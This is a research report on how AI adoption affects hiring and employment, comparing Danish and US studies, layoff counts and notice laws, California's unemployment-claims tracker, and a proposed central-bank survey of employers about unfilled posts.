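Relative to non-adopters, employment at firms that adopted AI was about 6 per cent below its earlier path after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025. The entire shortfall occurred at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees and came from reduced hiring. Adopters' employment was about 25 per cent below its path in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations. Wages did not change.

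These estimates depend heavily on the extended path. Suppose a firm grew by 4 per cent a year while the economy recovered from the pandemic, then returned to a more normal 1 per cent. After three years at the slower rate, it would be about 8 per cent below its extended path even if AI had no effect. The comparison with non-adopters removes this problem only if both groups slowed by similar amounts. Both groups matched their paths closely before 2023, but this offers little reassurance because Bonin and colleagues fitted each path to those same years.

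The size of the effect also varies with the method. In *Prompting Change* (June 2026), Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler put the shortfall at about 8 per cent over two years, or 14 per cent when they reweighted non-adopters to resemble adopters more closely. Every version shows a decline, but Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it, since a firm may adopt AI as part of a plan to stay small.

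The different periods studied don't fully explain why the two Danish teams disagree, because Bonin and colleagues already found a shortfall by the end of 2024. They studied firms across the economy, and their result depends on small firms. Humlum and Vestergaard studied selected occupations and compared workplaces by whether the employer encouraged chatbot use. The central bank study by Bonin and colleagues is more informative about 2025 because its data run later, but Humlum and Vestergaard's study relies less on extending a trend.

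Neither team found a clear effect on Denmark's total employment. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, said this suggested that the people firms would have hired if they hadn't adopted AI had found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

A broader European study, a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, also found that AI did not reduce employment, and estimated that it raised output per worker by 4 per cent. The study used data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. It predicted each European firm's use of AI from adoption among similar American firms, so that the firm's own circumstances would not distort the comparison. This method works only if the factors that drive adoption in an American industry do not separately affect hiring in its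 European counterpart.

### Job advertisements

If firms are leaving jobs unfilled, they should advertise fewer of them. In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) tested this at the Federal Reserve Board with online job postings from September 2023 to November 2025. They measured adoption by the share of businesses in an industry that told the Census Bureau they used AI, and separately by the share of a firm's earlier postings that asked for AI skills.

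Neither measure predicted fewer postings. Among about a million firms, those that had sought AI skills posted slightly more jobs over the next few months, and the difference disappeared after a year. Taken literally, the estimates would mean that AI raised job postings in 2025 by 0.04 to 0.13 per cent. Liu and Webber treat this as zero and do not interpret it as causal.

The industry results are much less precise. The estimate for adoption six months earlier is −0.032, with a standard error of 0.189. At the 10 per cent adoption rate of the time, that gives an effect on job postings of −0.3 per cent, with a margin of error from about −4 to +3 per cent. That range includes a 4 per cent fall, which would matter a great deal to people looking for work.

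Both measures also miss some of the firms that contact surveys have described. Job advertisements identify employers seeking machine learning specialists, which are probably expanding, but can miss a firm that uses AI to avoid replacing an invoice clerk. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker that used it only for invoices could reasonably have answered no.

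Liu and Webber counted all of a firm's postings together, so they could not detect a shift from junior to senior jobs. A newer study, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026), separates junior from senior postings. It combines 34.8 million job postings by US public companies with data on the use of more than 400 AI models. It measures a company's exposure by how much its share price moves with the total weekly use of AI agents.

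Companies with exposure to AI agents one standard deviation higher had 2.11 per cent lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20 per cent lower growth over nine months. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a more capable coding agent, the six-month difference was 4.73 per cent. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general had no statistically significant relationship with postings once the model included exposure to agents.

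This could help reconcile the American results. Liu and Webber's data end in 2025 and mostly reflect a period when chatbots were far more common than agents. But share prices move for many reasons, and investors may mark down companies that were going to hire less anyway. Tsyvinski checked the measure against what companies said about AI in securities filings and on earnings calls. This makes it more credible as a measure of AI use but does not rule out other causes of weak hiring.

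### How a real loss can disappear in the total

A large decline in one group of occupations can be small relative to total employment. If employment falls by 3 per cent in occupations that account for 10 per cent of jobs, total employment falls by 0.3 per cent. In the United States that is nearly half a million people, but only slightly more than an average benchmark revision.

Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 per cent of the jobs in Stanford's ADP sample in November 2022. About 57 per cent of them worked in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, so these exposed young workers held about 4.2 per cent of the sample's jobs. Their employment growth was 21 percentage points lower than that of their less exposed peers, a gap equal to about 0.9 per cent of the sample's employment over more than three and a half years. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the loss would average only about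 0.25 per cent of jobs a year.

Attrition also takes a long time to reduce employment. Suppose a group of employers has 100,000 staff, of whom 2 per cent leave each month, and hires 2,000 people a month to replace them. The employers then cut hiring by 10 per cent, to 1,800. In the first month, employment falls by only 200. It keeps falling until it reaches 90,000, when 2 per cent of staff is 1,800 people and hiring again matches departures. After $t$ months, the percentage fall is:

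$$\text{Fall} = 10 \times \left[1 - 0.98^t\right]$$

The last column of the table assumes that these employers have 10 per cent of all jobs and that nobody else hires the people they turn away.

| Months after the cut in hiring | Fall in the employers' staff | Fall in total employment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 2.2% | 0.22% |
| 24 | 3.8% | 0.38% |
| 36 | 5.2% | 0.52% |

In the United States, a fall of 0.22 per cent over a year would mean losing about 29,000 jobs a month, too few to detect in a single payroll report. The decline is even slower when fewer people leave. If only 1 per cent left each month, the same 10 per cent cut in hiring would reduce the employers' staff by 1.1 per cent in a year.

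By the same arithmetic, if turnover is 2 per cent a month, the Danish shortfall of 11 per cent after nearly three years would require adopters to hire about a fifth fewer people than they otherwise would have. Both managers and job applicants would notice a reduction that large.

### Why the studies disagree with each other

Some of the findings seem to conflict only because the studies measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a relative decline in employment among young workers but no widespread loss of jobs, which is compatible with the Budget Lab's finding that the occupational mix was stable. A fall in one group's employment relative to another's does not show whether total employment rose or fell.

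*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, a working paper by Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) on 41 countries, separates two effects that can work in opposite directions. AI can make a whole firm more productive, which may lead it to hire more people of every kind, and it can also take over tasks that particular workers did. Suppose juniors are a fifth of a firm's workforce. If growth raises the firm's demand for all staff by 5 per cent while AI lowers its demand for juniors by 12 per cent, the firm employs about 7 per cent fewer juniors and 2.6 per cent more people overall. Accurate studies of this firm could therefore show employment falling or rising, depending on whether they counted junior staff or all staff.

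Studies also differ in which firms they count as AI users. About 18 per cent of US firms used AI at the end of 2025 on the Census Bureau's measure, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026) reported a European survey in which 60 per cent of firms with fewer than ten workers and almost 90 per cent of those with at least 250 used AI. The two surveys cover different firms and ask different questions. If a study misclassifies many users as non-users, the group it treats as non-users also contains users, and the estimated effect of AI on employment shrinks towards zero.

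Wider adoption will make it even harder to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. In the New York Fed's region, 61 per cent of service firms used AI in August 2026, up from 25 per cent two years earlier, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the bank's research blog. The remaining non-users may be unusual firms, such as ones with little office work. Non-users can also be affected by other firms' AI. A consultancy may lose work because its clients use AI, as some contacts in Norway reported, and its losses would make the estimated effect of adoption too small. An adopter's rival may hire the graduates the adopter turned down, and that hiring would make the estimated effect too large.

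Comparing exposed industries can instead overstate job losses from AI. Employment has fallen in Denmark's exposed industries, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the decline to firms that adopted AI. The rest arose because those industries had more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. Unless AI also reduced employment at firms that didn't adopt it, comparing only industries would attribute about four times as many job losses to AI as it caused.

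Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That is a fair assessment of claims that AI caused the harm. There is stronger evidence that hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI has been weak, since this appears in both American payroll records and Danish registers.

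### What firms can see that the data cannot

A manager who decides to fill nine vacancies instead of ten knows about the cut immediately, but in the attrition example, employment has fallen by only 0.6 per cent three months later. The firm's report and the payroll figures can both be accurate, because the report describes hiring while the payroll figures count everyone who works there.

Official US statistics are poorly suited to checking what the manager says. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, explains that the payroll survey does not record occupation or age. The government's survey of job openings covers about 16,000 workplaces and has no figures by occupation. Records that link individual workers to their employers arrive four to six months late and leave out occupation. If accounting firms across the country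 hired fewer trainees, none of these sources could show it directly.

Firms also describe their own cuts without knowing what happened to the people they did not hire. If a central bank added up firms' reports of unfilled posts, it would count gross losses at some employers but miss the gains at others, which total employment includes.

The Danish results on firm size pose a problem for contact surveys. Large firms that adopted AI shifted employment from exposed occupations to others, while their total headcount stayed on its earlier trend. A large firm could therefore report that it needed fewer trainees and still employ as many people as expected. Headcount fell at small firms, which a central bank is less likely to interview. Contacts in Norway, by contrast, expected AI to reduce labour demand most at large firms. They may have been thinking of junior posts, or the two countries may differ.

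Not all firms report job losses. The New York Fed titled its summary of its August 2026 survey *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs*. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85 per cent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. An employer whose staff do this gets more work done but does not immediately need fewer people.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and convenient excuses

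The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so higher borrowing costs could explain some of the weak hiring that followed. If they were the main cause, the gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI should have narrowed when rates came down, but it kept widening. Hiring should also have been weakest, for workers of all ages, in jobs that depend on borrowing, such as construction, which has low AI exposure. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the ADP estimate, although the adjustment uses data from before 2020 and may not capture how higher rates affected technology companies. If hiring falls across all ages and occupations after the rate rise of September 2026, that would point to interest rates, while a fall mainly among juniors in exposed jobs would not.

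Many employers also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting that. If so, the decline should be largest at the firms that expanded most in 2021 and 2022, and it should stop once employment returns to normal. Among young workers in the ADP data, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and then fell about 30, so only 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier gain. Leaving out technology firms, which are often accused of over-hiring, made little difference. Over-hiring therefore probably explains some of the fall but not the continued decline since late 2022. A stronger test would compare firms that grew equally fast in 2021 and 2022 but differed in their later use of AI.

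Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could account for the fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed occupations, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. People can do many of these jobs from home, and young employees may be harder to train remotely. If remote work is the cause, AI exposure should make no difference in jobs that people cannot do remotely. In the ADP data it still does, for example among bank tellers and receptionists. The two studies use different data, and nobody has yet established which gives the better answer.

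Finally, firms may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. If so, they should cut jobs AI cannot help with as deeply as jobs it can, their sales should be falling, and they should hire again when orders recover. If AI is doing the work instead, the jobs should stay unfilled while output holds steady or grows. The Danish central bank's results fit the second pattern better, because employment fell much further in exposed occupations than in others. The results also do not rely on firms' explanations for cuts, since firms reported only whether they used AI, and the employment figures came from pay records. But employment in less exposed occupations at the same firms was also 7 per cent below its earlier path, so AI may not have been their only reason for hiring less.

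## Layoff notices and public dashboards that track AI job losses

Several organisations regularly publish figures on jobs lost to AI. Most count layoffs, but the firms that talk to central banks mostly describe leaving posts unfilled, and the payroll studies also point to weaker hiring. A policymaker who relied on the published figures would therefore be tracking what seems, so far, to be the less common kind of job loss.

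### Announced job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. It publishes the figures soon after each month ends. Those for November 2026 came out on 3 December and showed 75,321 cuts (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them (CFi.CN, 2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*). From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

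AI's share of all announced job cuts rose from about 5 to 21 per cent. Part of that rise comes from a fall in government cuts, from roughly 300,000 in the first 11 months of 2025 to 23,794 in the same months of 2026. If no government employer blamed AI, AI's share of the remaining cuts still rose from about 6 to 21 per cent. But outside government, cuts for all other reasons fell by almost 300,000 while cuts blamed on AI rose by about 88,000. The same pattern would appear if some employers had only changed the reason they gave.

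In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, 59 per cent said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders", according to a bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 951* (2026). The survey does not show how many of these explanations were false, since managers may have emphasised AI where it did play a part.

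The layoffs that companies attribute to AI are also few compared with ordinary turnover. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of them between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). US employers laid off about 1.7 million people in May 2026, so the monthly average is roughly 0.3 per cent of that month's total. The true share could be considerably higher, because many employers never announce their layoffs or explain them publicly.

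A single company can dominate a month's count. November's AI figure was more than 16 times October's. That month, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, partly through automation. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, had 15,790 announced cuts in November, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. The company's plan may therefore explain much of the jump in the AI figure. The announcement gives long notice of the losses, but it does not show when they will happen or whether they will come from layoffs or from not replacing people who leave.

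### Notices that employers must file

Employers might be more careful about the reason they give on a legal form than in a press release. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require large employers to give notice before a mass layoff. In 2025 New York began asking employers to say on these notices whether a layoff was related to AI. Giella reported that no notice had cited AI by December 2026.

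Giella offers two explanations, that AI is not driving layoffs or that employers are not reporting accurately. The first is hard to reconcile with the Challenger count, in which employers across the country blamed AI for a fifth of their cuts. New York also had layoffs to report, with employers there announcing 5,334 in November alone. More likely, firms answer differently depending on who is asking. An executive who attributes layoffs to AI to please investors has little reason to do so on a state form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

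The lack of AI notices is also consistent with the October Beige Book, which reported that large New York organisations were cutting particular roles or pausing hiring. Neither a hiring pause nor a small round of cuts requires a notice.

California's new law asks for more detail. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the text. If AI or other automation caused a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must state:

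- how many people will lose their jobs because of it, and in which occupations and locations
- which of their tasks the technology will do
- what type of AI system or other technology it is

The state must publish a summary every quarter. The law has no delayed start date, so it would normally apply from 1 January 2027, although Giella gives July 2027.

These details would help an analyst check an employer's claim, for example by asking whether the named software can do the listed tasks. But the employer still decides whether AI was a substantial cause. The new law also keeps the old coverage thresholds and penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The rules apply only to layoffs of at least 50 people within 30 days at sites with at least 75 employees. A company that dismissed 45 people in March and another 45 in May would not have to file a notice.

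An earlier version of the bill would also have required employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, and to report how many recently occupied posts they had decided not to refill. Legislators removed this provision. The final law instead requires the Employment Development Department, the state agency that runs unemployment insurance, to report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. The report may, but need not, recommend a hiring notice.

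Even the abandoned rule would have missed much of what business contacts describe. It applied only when hiring for an occupation had ended permanently, and the June 2026 draft required AI to be the only cause. An accounting firm that cut its trainee intake from ten to three would not have had to report the cut, because it would still be hiring trainees.

The table compares the main rules and proposals. The Conference Board's *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection* describes the federal bills. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) covers a separate New York bill. Supporters were still urging the governor to sign it in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

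| Rule or bill | What employers report | Covers unfilled posts? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice | Whether a mass layoff is related to AI | No | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether a mass layoff is related to AI or other technology | No | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Jobs, tasks and technology involved in a mass layoff | No | Signed September 2026 |
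| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly report on AI's effect on hiring and business practices, from firms with more than 50 staff | Possibly | Awaiting signature in August 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI | Yes | In Congress in December 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (federal) | AI's estimated share of the job losses in a mass layoff | Possibly, through new survey questions | In Congress in May 2026 |
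| Workforce Transparency Act (federal) | AI use at work, reported voluntarily | Not directly | In Congress in May 2026 |

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act comes closest to covering what contacts describe. Senators from both parties introduced it in autumn 2025, and a version reached the House of Representatives in June 2026. Employers would have to decide which posts were unfilled "substantially" because of AI, and the Department of Labor would publish the results every quarter. Many employers would find that decision difficult, because although the payroll shows that a departing clerk's post existed, there may be no record of a post that a growing firm decided not to create.

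The Workforce Transparency Act avoids this problem by not asking employers to attribute job losses to AI. This makes the Act more acceptable to business, and several leading AI companies have endorsed it, but it also makes the Act less useful as a warning. Because reporting would be voluntary, employers proud of their use of AI would probably respond more readily than those that had stopped recruiting graduates.

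### California's unemployment dashboard

On 25 June 2026 California launched the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, a public dashboard that the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, in *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026), described as "an early warning system". The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, developed it with the Employment Development Department. Employers do not have to report anything for it, because it uses applications for unemployment benefits:

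1. A laid-off worker applies for benefits and chooses their previous occupation from a list.
2. Researchers match the occupation to two AI exposure scores. One uses the ratings by Eloundou and co-authors of what a language model could speed up, and the other uses data on how often people use Claude for the occupation's tasks.
3. They classify each claim as high, moderate or low exposure. The high group has the top quarter of scores and includes customer service representatives and software developers.
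4. Each month they publish the number and share of claims in each group, broken down by age, education, gender, industry, race and region.

This approach improves on layoff notices by including people who lose their jobs in small layoffs and by not depending on the employer's explanation. Without that explanation, however, the tracker cannot distinguish a programmer who lost a job to AI from one whose employer lost a big customer.

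The results are available within weeks. The October figures came out on 12 November, and the November figures are due on 17 December, according to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*.

However, the headline figure is a three-month average, which delays the signal. If monthly claims from highly exposed occupations jumped from 50,000 to 56,000 and stayed there, the average would rise by only 2,000 in the first month and would not show the full increase until the third.

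In October 2026 the average fell from about 50,500 to 49,800 claims on the measure of what AI could do, and from 65,800 to 64,500 on the measure based on Claude use. The California Policy Lab said both declines were within the range of recent fluctuations, but its monthly summary does not give that range.

The September update reported a modest increase in claims after seasonal adjustment, but the unadjusted figures printed below that fell by 4.4 and 9.1 per cent. Both could be true, since claims normally vary with the time of year. Anyone basing a decision on the tracker would need to decide in advance which series to use.

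### What the tracker has found

In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) analysed claims up to May 2026 and found no evidence that claims from occupations exposed to AI were rising statewide. The most exposed occupations accounted for 30.3 per cent of claims in 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8 per cent in 2017 to 2019, but they found no statistically significant increase in the share.

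Claims did rise in some groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree, monthly claims from highly exposed occupations rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from highly exposed occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area also rose by more than half after ChatGPT's release and stayed higher than before.

AI is unlikely to explain most of the initial jump in claims because of the timing. Claims among graduates peaked only eight months after ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of claimants' occupations to AI had started to rise several months before the release. Hyman and colleagues think the early increase probably happened because the labour market was adjusting after the pandemic, which included technology companies reversing their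 rapid hiring. They find it harder to explain without AI why claims stayed higher into 2026, but they do not say that AI was the cause.

The tracker was tested on six large employers that had publicly announced layoffs linked to AI, planned for between March 2024 and April 2025. The test took the planned dates from WARN notices and counted benefit claims from each employer's former staff. Before the layoffs, former staff of the six employers filed a combined total of about 100 claims a week. Claims rose sharply in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for several weeks, and a disproportionate number came from highly exposed occupations. After allowing for normal turnover, about 58 per cent of the people affected claimed benefits within ten weeks.

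This shows that many people who lose such jobs claim benefits, which was not obvious beforehand. But the researchers already knew which employers to look at and when, whereas a statewide monitor has to detect the same claims among everyone else's. Suppose 3,600 Californians in highly exposed jobs were laid off because of AI over three months. If 58 per cent claimed benefits within that period, they would add about 2,100 claims, or 700 a month. That is the size of the change in October, which the California Policy Lab considered ordinary. A loss of several thousand jobs could therefore go unnoticed in the statewide figure, although it might be visible in those for one region or industry.

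The tracker also covers young people poorly, although the payroll evidence of harm is strongest for them. Many have not worked long enough to qualify for benefits. The dashboard's charts leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because the small numbers make the data erratic, though the downloadable file includes them. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate increase in claims among younger workers in exposed occupations, but they do not treat this as contradicting the payroll studies, since young people are less likely to claim. The tracker also misses the self-employed and people who quickly find another job.

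### No trigger and no set response

California has not said what tracker reading would lead it to act. The governor's launch statement says the tracker could show where the state might need to offer job-search support, retraining or advice on health coverage, but it commits no money. Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026) quotes Ben Hyman, one of the researchers, describing the findings as "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response".

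This caution is reasonable because the measure cannot identify the cause of a layoff. It also means claims could rise for a year while officials described each month's increase as modest. The tracker provides public data, but a complete warning system would also need a rule for deciding when a change is large enough to matter.

The state may add other signals. The executive order behind the tracker, announced on 21 May, also called for a report on early economic warning signs (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026). It gave officials 180 days, or until mid-November, to recommend changes to the layoff-notice law that could give earlier warning.

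### Why unfilled posts go uncounted

Suppose three insurers in California each have a claims office with 400 staff, and each cuts 60 jobs because AI can do the work. The table shows what the existing monitors would record.

| How the office loses 60 posts | Challenger count | California layoff notice | Benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lays off 60 people at once | Up to 60, if the insurer announces the cuts and blames AI | One, naming AI if the insurer considers it a substantial cause | About 35 |
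| Lays off 30 people in March and 30 in June | Up to 60, on the same conditions | None | About 35 |
| Does not replace 60 people who leave over 18 months | Probably none | None | Few or none |

The claims column uses the 58 per cent rate from the test of six employers. All three offices end up with 340 staff, and local job seekers lose the same number of openings in each case. Yet the last insurer, which behaves most like the firms in the Beige Book, could be missing from all three monitors. It would have no layoffs to count, so changing the warning threshold would not help.

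Monitors that count employees, such as Stanford's monthly indicators of employment in occupations exposed to AI, can detect all three cases. The counts fall when a post stays empty, whatever the employer says about it, but they fall slowly and don't show the reason.

Monitors could also ask employers about vacancies directly, as the Australian Bureau of Statistics did in August 2026, but none of the American ones does. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add questions about AI's effects on the workforce to some US surveys. Better survey data would also help the AI Workforce Research Hub, which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed for the Department of Labor in July 2025 to analyse AI's effects on jobs. Gaps in federal payroll statistics make that analysis difficult.

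California's executive order includes something closer to a contact survey. According to the law firm Littler, the Employment Development Department must report twice a year until the end of 2027 on what businesses say about the role of technology in their hiring and staffing decisions. These reports could include positions that never appear in layoff notices or benefit claims, but six months between reports is a long gap for early warning.

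## Designing the early-warning survey

No existing American monitor regularly asks employers how many posts they have left empty, or why. The survey proposed here would let a central bank ask both questions. No bank runs it in this form. Its sizes and wording are starting points for a pilot, and the firms in its worked examples are invented.

### What the survey should predict

The bank has to choose a measurable target before it writes any questions. A warning of "job losses from AI" could never turn out wrong, because some firm will always have lost some jobs. The proposed target is a shortfall in hiring, beyond what demand explains, in the occupations most exposed to AI over the next 12 months. Employment in those occupations is a secondary target because it responds slowly to a cut in hiring.

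The shortfall for a group of occupations is:

$$G = \hat{H} - H$$

Here $H$ is the percentage change in hires over the year, and $\hat{H}$ is the change that normally accompanies the growth in employers' sales, estimated from the years before ChatGPT. Suppose hiring in exposed occupations has usually grown twice as fast as sales, and sales grow by 2 per cent. Hiring should then grow by 4 per cent, so if it falls by 6 per cent, the shortfall is 10 percentage points. Taxes or interest rates may explain part of that shortfall. If less exposed occupations have a shortfall of 4 points in the same year, the target is the remaining 6 points.

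Both adjustments can remove some of AI's effect. Subtracting the change in employment in less exposed occupations cancels any loss that AI causes across all occupations. Adjusting for sales hides job losses at firms whose customers have switched to AI, so the survey has to ask about those customers separately. The bank should publish the formula, the data source and the 12-month window before the first round.

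### Which firms to ask

The panel would have 600 responding firms a quarter. Choosing them purely at random would bring in too few larger firms. Firms with 1 to 49 employees make up 95 per cent of US firms but only 26.6 per cent of employment, according to TechInformed. A random sample would include about 570 of these small firms, leaving about 30 larger ones to represent nearly three-quarters of all jobs.

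The bank should instead stratify, dividing firms into groups and sampling each group separately. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American financial executives and grouped their firms into four broad industries (manufacturing and construction, low-skill services, high-skill services, and finance) and three sizes (under 100 employees, 100 to 499, and 500 or more). Splitting each of those 12 combinations into firms with high and low AI exposure gives 24 groups of 25 firms. A firm's exposure would be the share of its staff in exposed occupations, which separates a call-centre operator from a cleaning company of the same size.

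Each firm would answer once a quarter for two years, with a third of the panel answering each month. Every quarter 75 firms would leave and 75 would join. The U.S. Census Bureau already rotates firms in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of 1.2 million businesses in six panels. Each business reports every 12 weeks for a year, according to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). A year is slightly too short for the bank, which needs to compare a firm's 12-month plan with what the firm did. Over two years, it could check the plans from each firm's first four rounds.

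Rotation also brings in young firms, which may need fewer people from the start. When a firm on the panel closes, the bank should record all its jobs as lost in that quarter instead of dropping the firm. Otherwise the survey would miss those losses, as the textile reports did when the surviving mills described growth.

Getting honest answers from the right people is harder than drawing the sample. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) used central bank and university panels covering nearly 6,000 firms in four countries. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, confirm their identities and do not pay them. The paper cites research showing that impostors can make up as much as 80 per cent of respondents in paid online surveys of groups such as executives.

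Even a large official survey can have a low response rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from about 117,000 firms to the Census Bureau's AI questions, a response rate of about 10 per cent. Suppose AI has reduced hiring at 10 per cent of firms, but those firms are half as likely to answer as others. The survey would then put the share at about 5 per cent, and a bigger sample would not correct the error. A central bank's best protection is probably its existing relationships with firms, along with checking whether firms that stop answering had been shrinking.

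A separate group of 60 staffing agencies, outsourcing firms and freelance platforms would report how many workers their clients had requested in each occupation. Clients can cancel this kind of work without waiting for an employee to leave. Teutloff and co-authors, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, found that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50 per cent, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 per cent. The bank should publish the agencies' answers separately, to avoid counting some lost posts twice. Sixty firms are too few to measure a national share, but enough to suggest which occupations the bank should ask employers about next.

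### What 600 firms can detect

If the firms were a simple random sample, the margin of error for a share $p$ would be:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When $p$ is 10 per cent and $n$ is 600, the margin is 2.4 percentage points. It rises to 4.2 points for the 200 firms that answer in a single month, and to 5.9 points for 100 firms in one industry. The bank should therefore base its main figure on a full quarter and combine several quarters before comparing industries.

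Suppose the share of firms leaving posts empty because of AI rises from 10 to 15 per cent. With two separate samples of 600 firms, the margin of error for the change is 3.7 points. The survey can therefore detect a 5-point rise, but would still miss it about one time in four because of chance differences between the samples.

Surveying the same firms again makes a rise easier to detect. Suppose all 600 firms answer twice, and 60 report an effect the first time. In the second round, 15 of those 60 no longer report one and 45 other firms now do, raising the total to 90. Only the 60 firms that changed their answers add uncertainty about the trend, so the margin of error for the 5-point rise falls to about 2.5 points. Replacing an eighth of the panel each quarter slightly reduces this gain.

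Weighting firms by employment makes the estimate less precise, because a few large employers then determine much of the result. If the weights vary so much that their standard deviation equals their average, 600 firms are only as informative as 300 equally weighted ones. The margin around 10 per cent rises to 3.4 points, and the panel would miss the rise to 15 per cent about half the time if the samples were separate. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, for example, the weighted answers imply that AI will reduce US employment by about 502,000 in 2026, with a margin of error from 262,000 to 741,000.

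The bank should publish both the share of firms affected, which is better for detecting a change, and the share of jobs affected, which matters more to policymakers. It should recruit 1,200 firms if it can afford to.

### The questions

The questionnaire would have eight questions:

1. How many people did the firm employ in the pay period that includes the 12th of last month, and how many three months earlier? How many of them were in clerical, customer service, software and junior professional jobs? By what percentage did sales volumes change over those three months?
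2. How many employees left during that time? How many of their posts has the firm filled, how many is it trying to fill, and how many will it leave empty?
3. How many hires had the firm budgeted for but then cancelled, and how many did it postpone? How many of these were entry-level?
4. How many people did the firm lay off, and from which jobs?
5. How many people does the firm expect to employ in 6 months and in 12 months? Give a lowest, most likely and highest figure for each.
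6. What were the main reasons for the empty posts, cancelled hires and layoffs? Rank up to three and give the number of posts for each. The options, in random order, are weak sales, wage and tax costs, borrowing costs, a lack of suitable applicants, work moved to another supplier or country, AI or other software doing the work, customers using AI instead of buying from the firm, and other.
7. Which tasks that employees did three months ago does AI now do? About how many hours a week did they take?
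8. Compared with what the firm would have done without AI, how many posts has AI removed or prevented in the past three months, and how many has it added? How many of each does the firm expect over the next 6 months and the next 12?

The dates in the first question match those in the official US payroll survey, so the bank can compare its results with the official ones. The second question separates posts that are empty for good from those the firm is still trying to fill. The last question includes posts that a growing firm never budgeted for, which the third would miss.

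#### Numbers instead of categories

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives to choose among five categories for AI's effect on employment, and counted a small effect as 2.5 per cent and a large one as 7.5 per cent. On that basis, firms expected AI to reduce their employment by an average of 0.7 per cent over three years. Eight per cent of firms expected a large cut, and if those cuts averaged 10 per cent instead of 7.5, the average reduction would be 0.9 per cent. Asking firms how many posts they expect to gain or lose removes the need to assume a size for each category.

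The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) asks whether AI increased, decreased or did not change total employment. A company that lost five of its 5,000 jobs to AI and one that lost half its jobs would both choose "decreased". In 2026 the bureau proposed asking about AI's effect on total staff and on new employees in every round, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). This would be valuable because such a large survey could estimate the share of firms affected far more precisely than a panel of 600. The smaller panel could then concentrate on how many jobs are affected, in which occupations and why.

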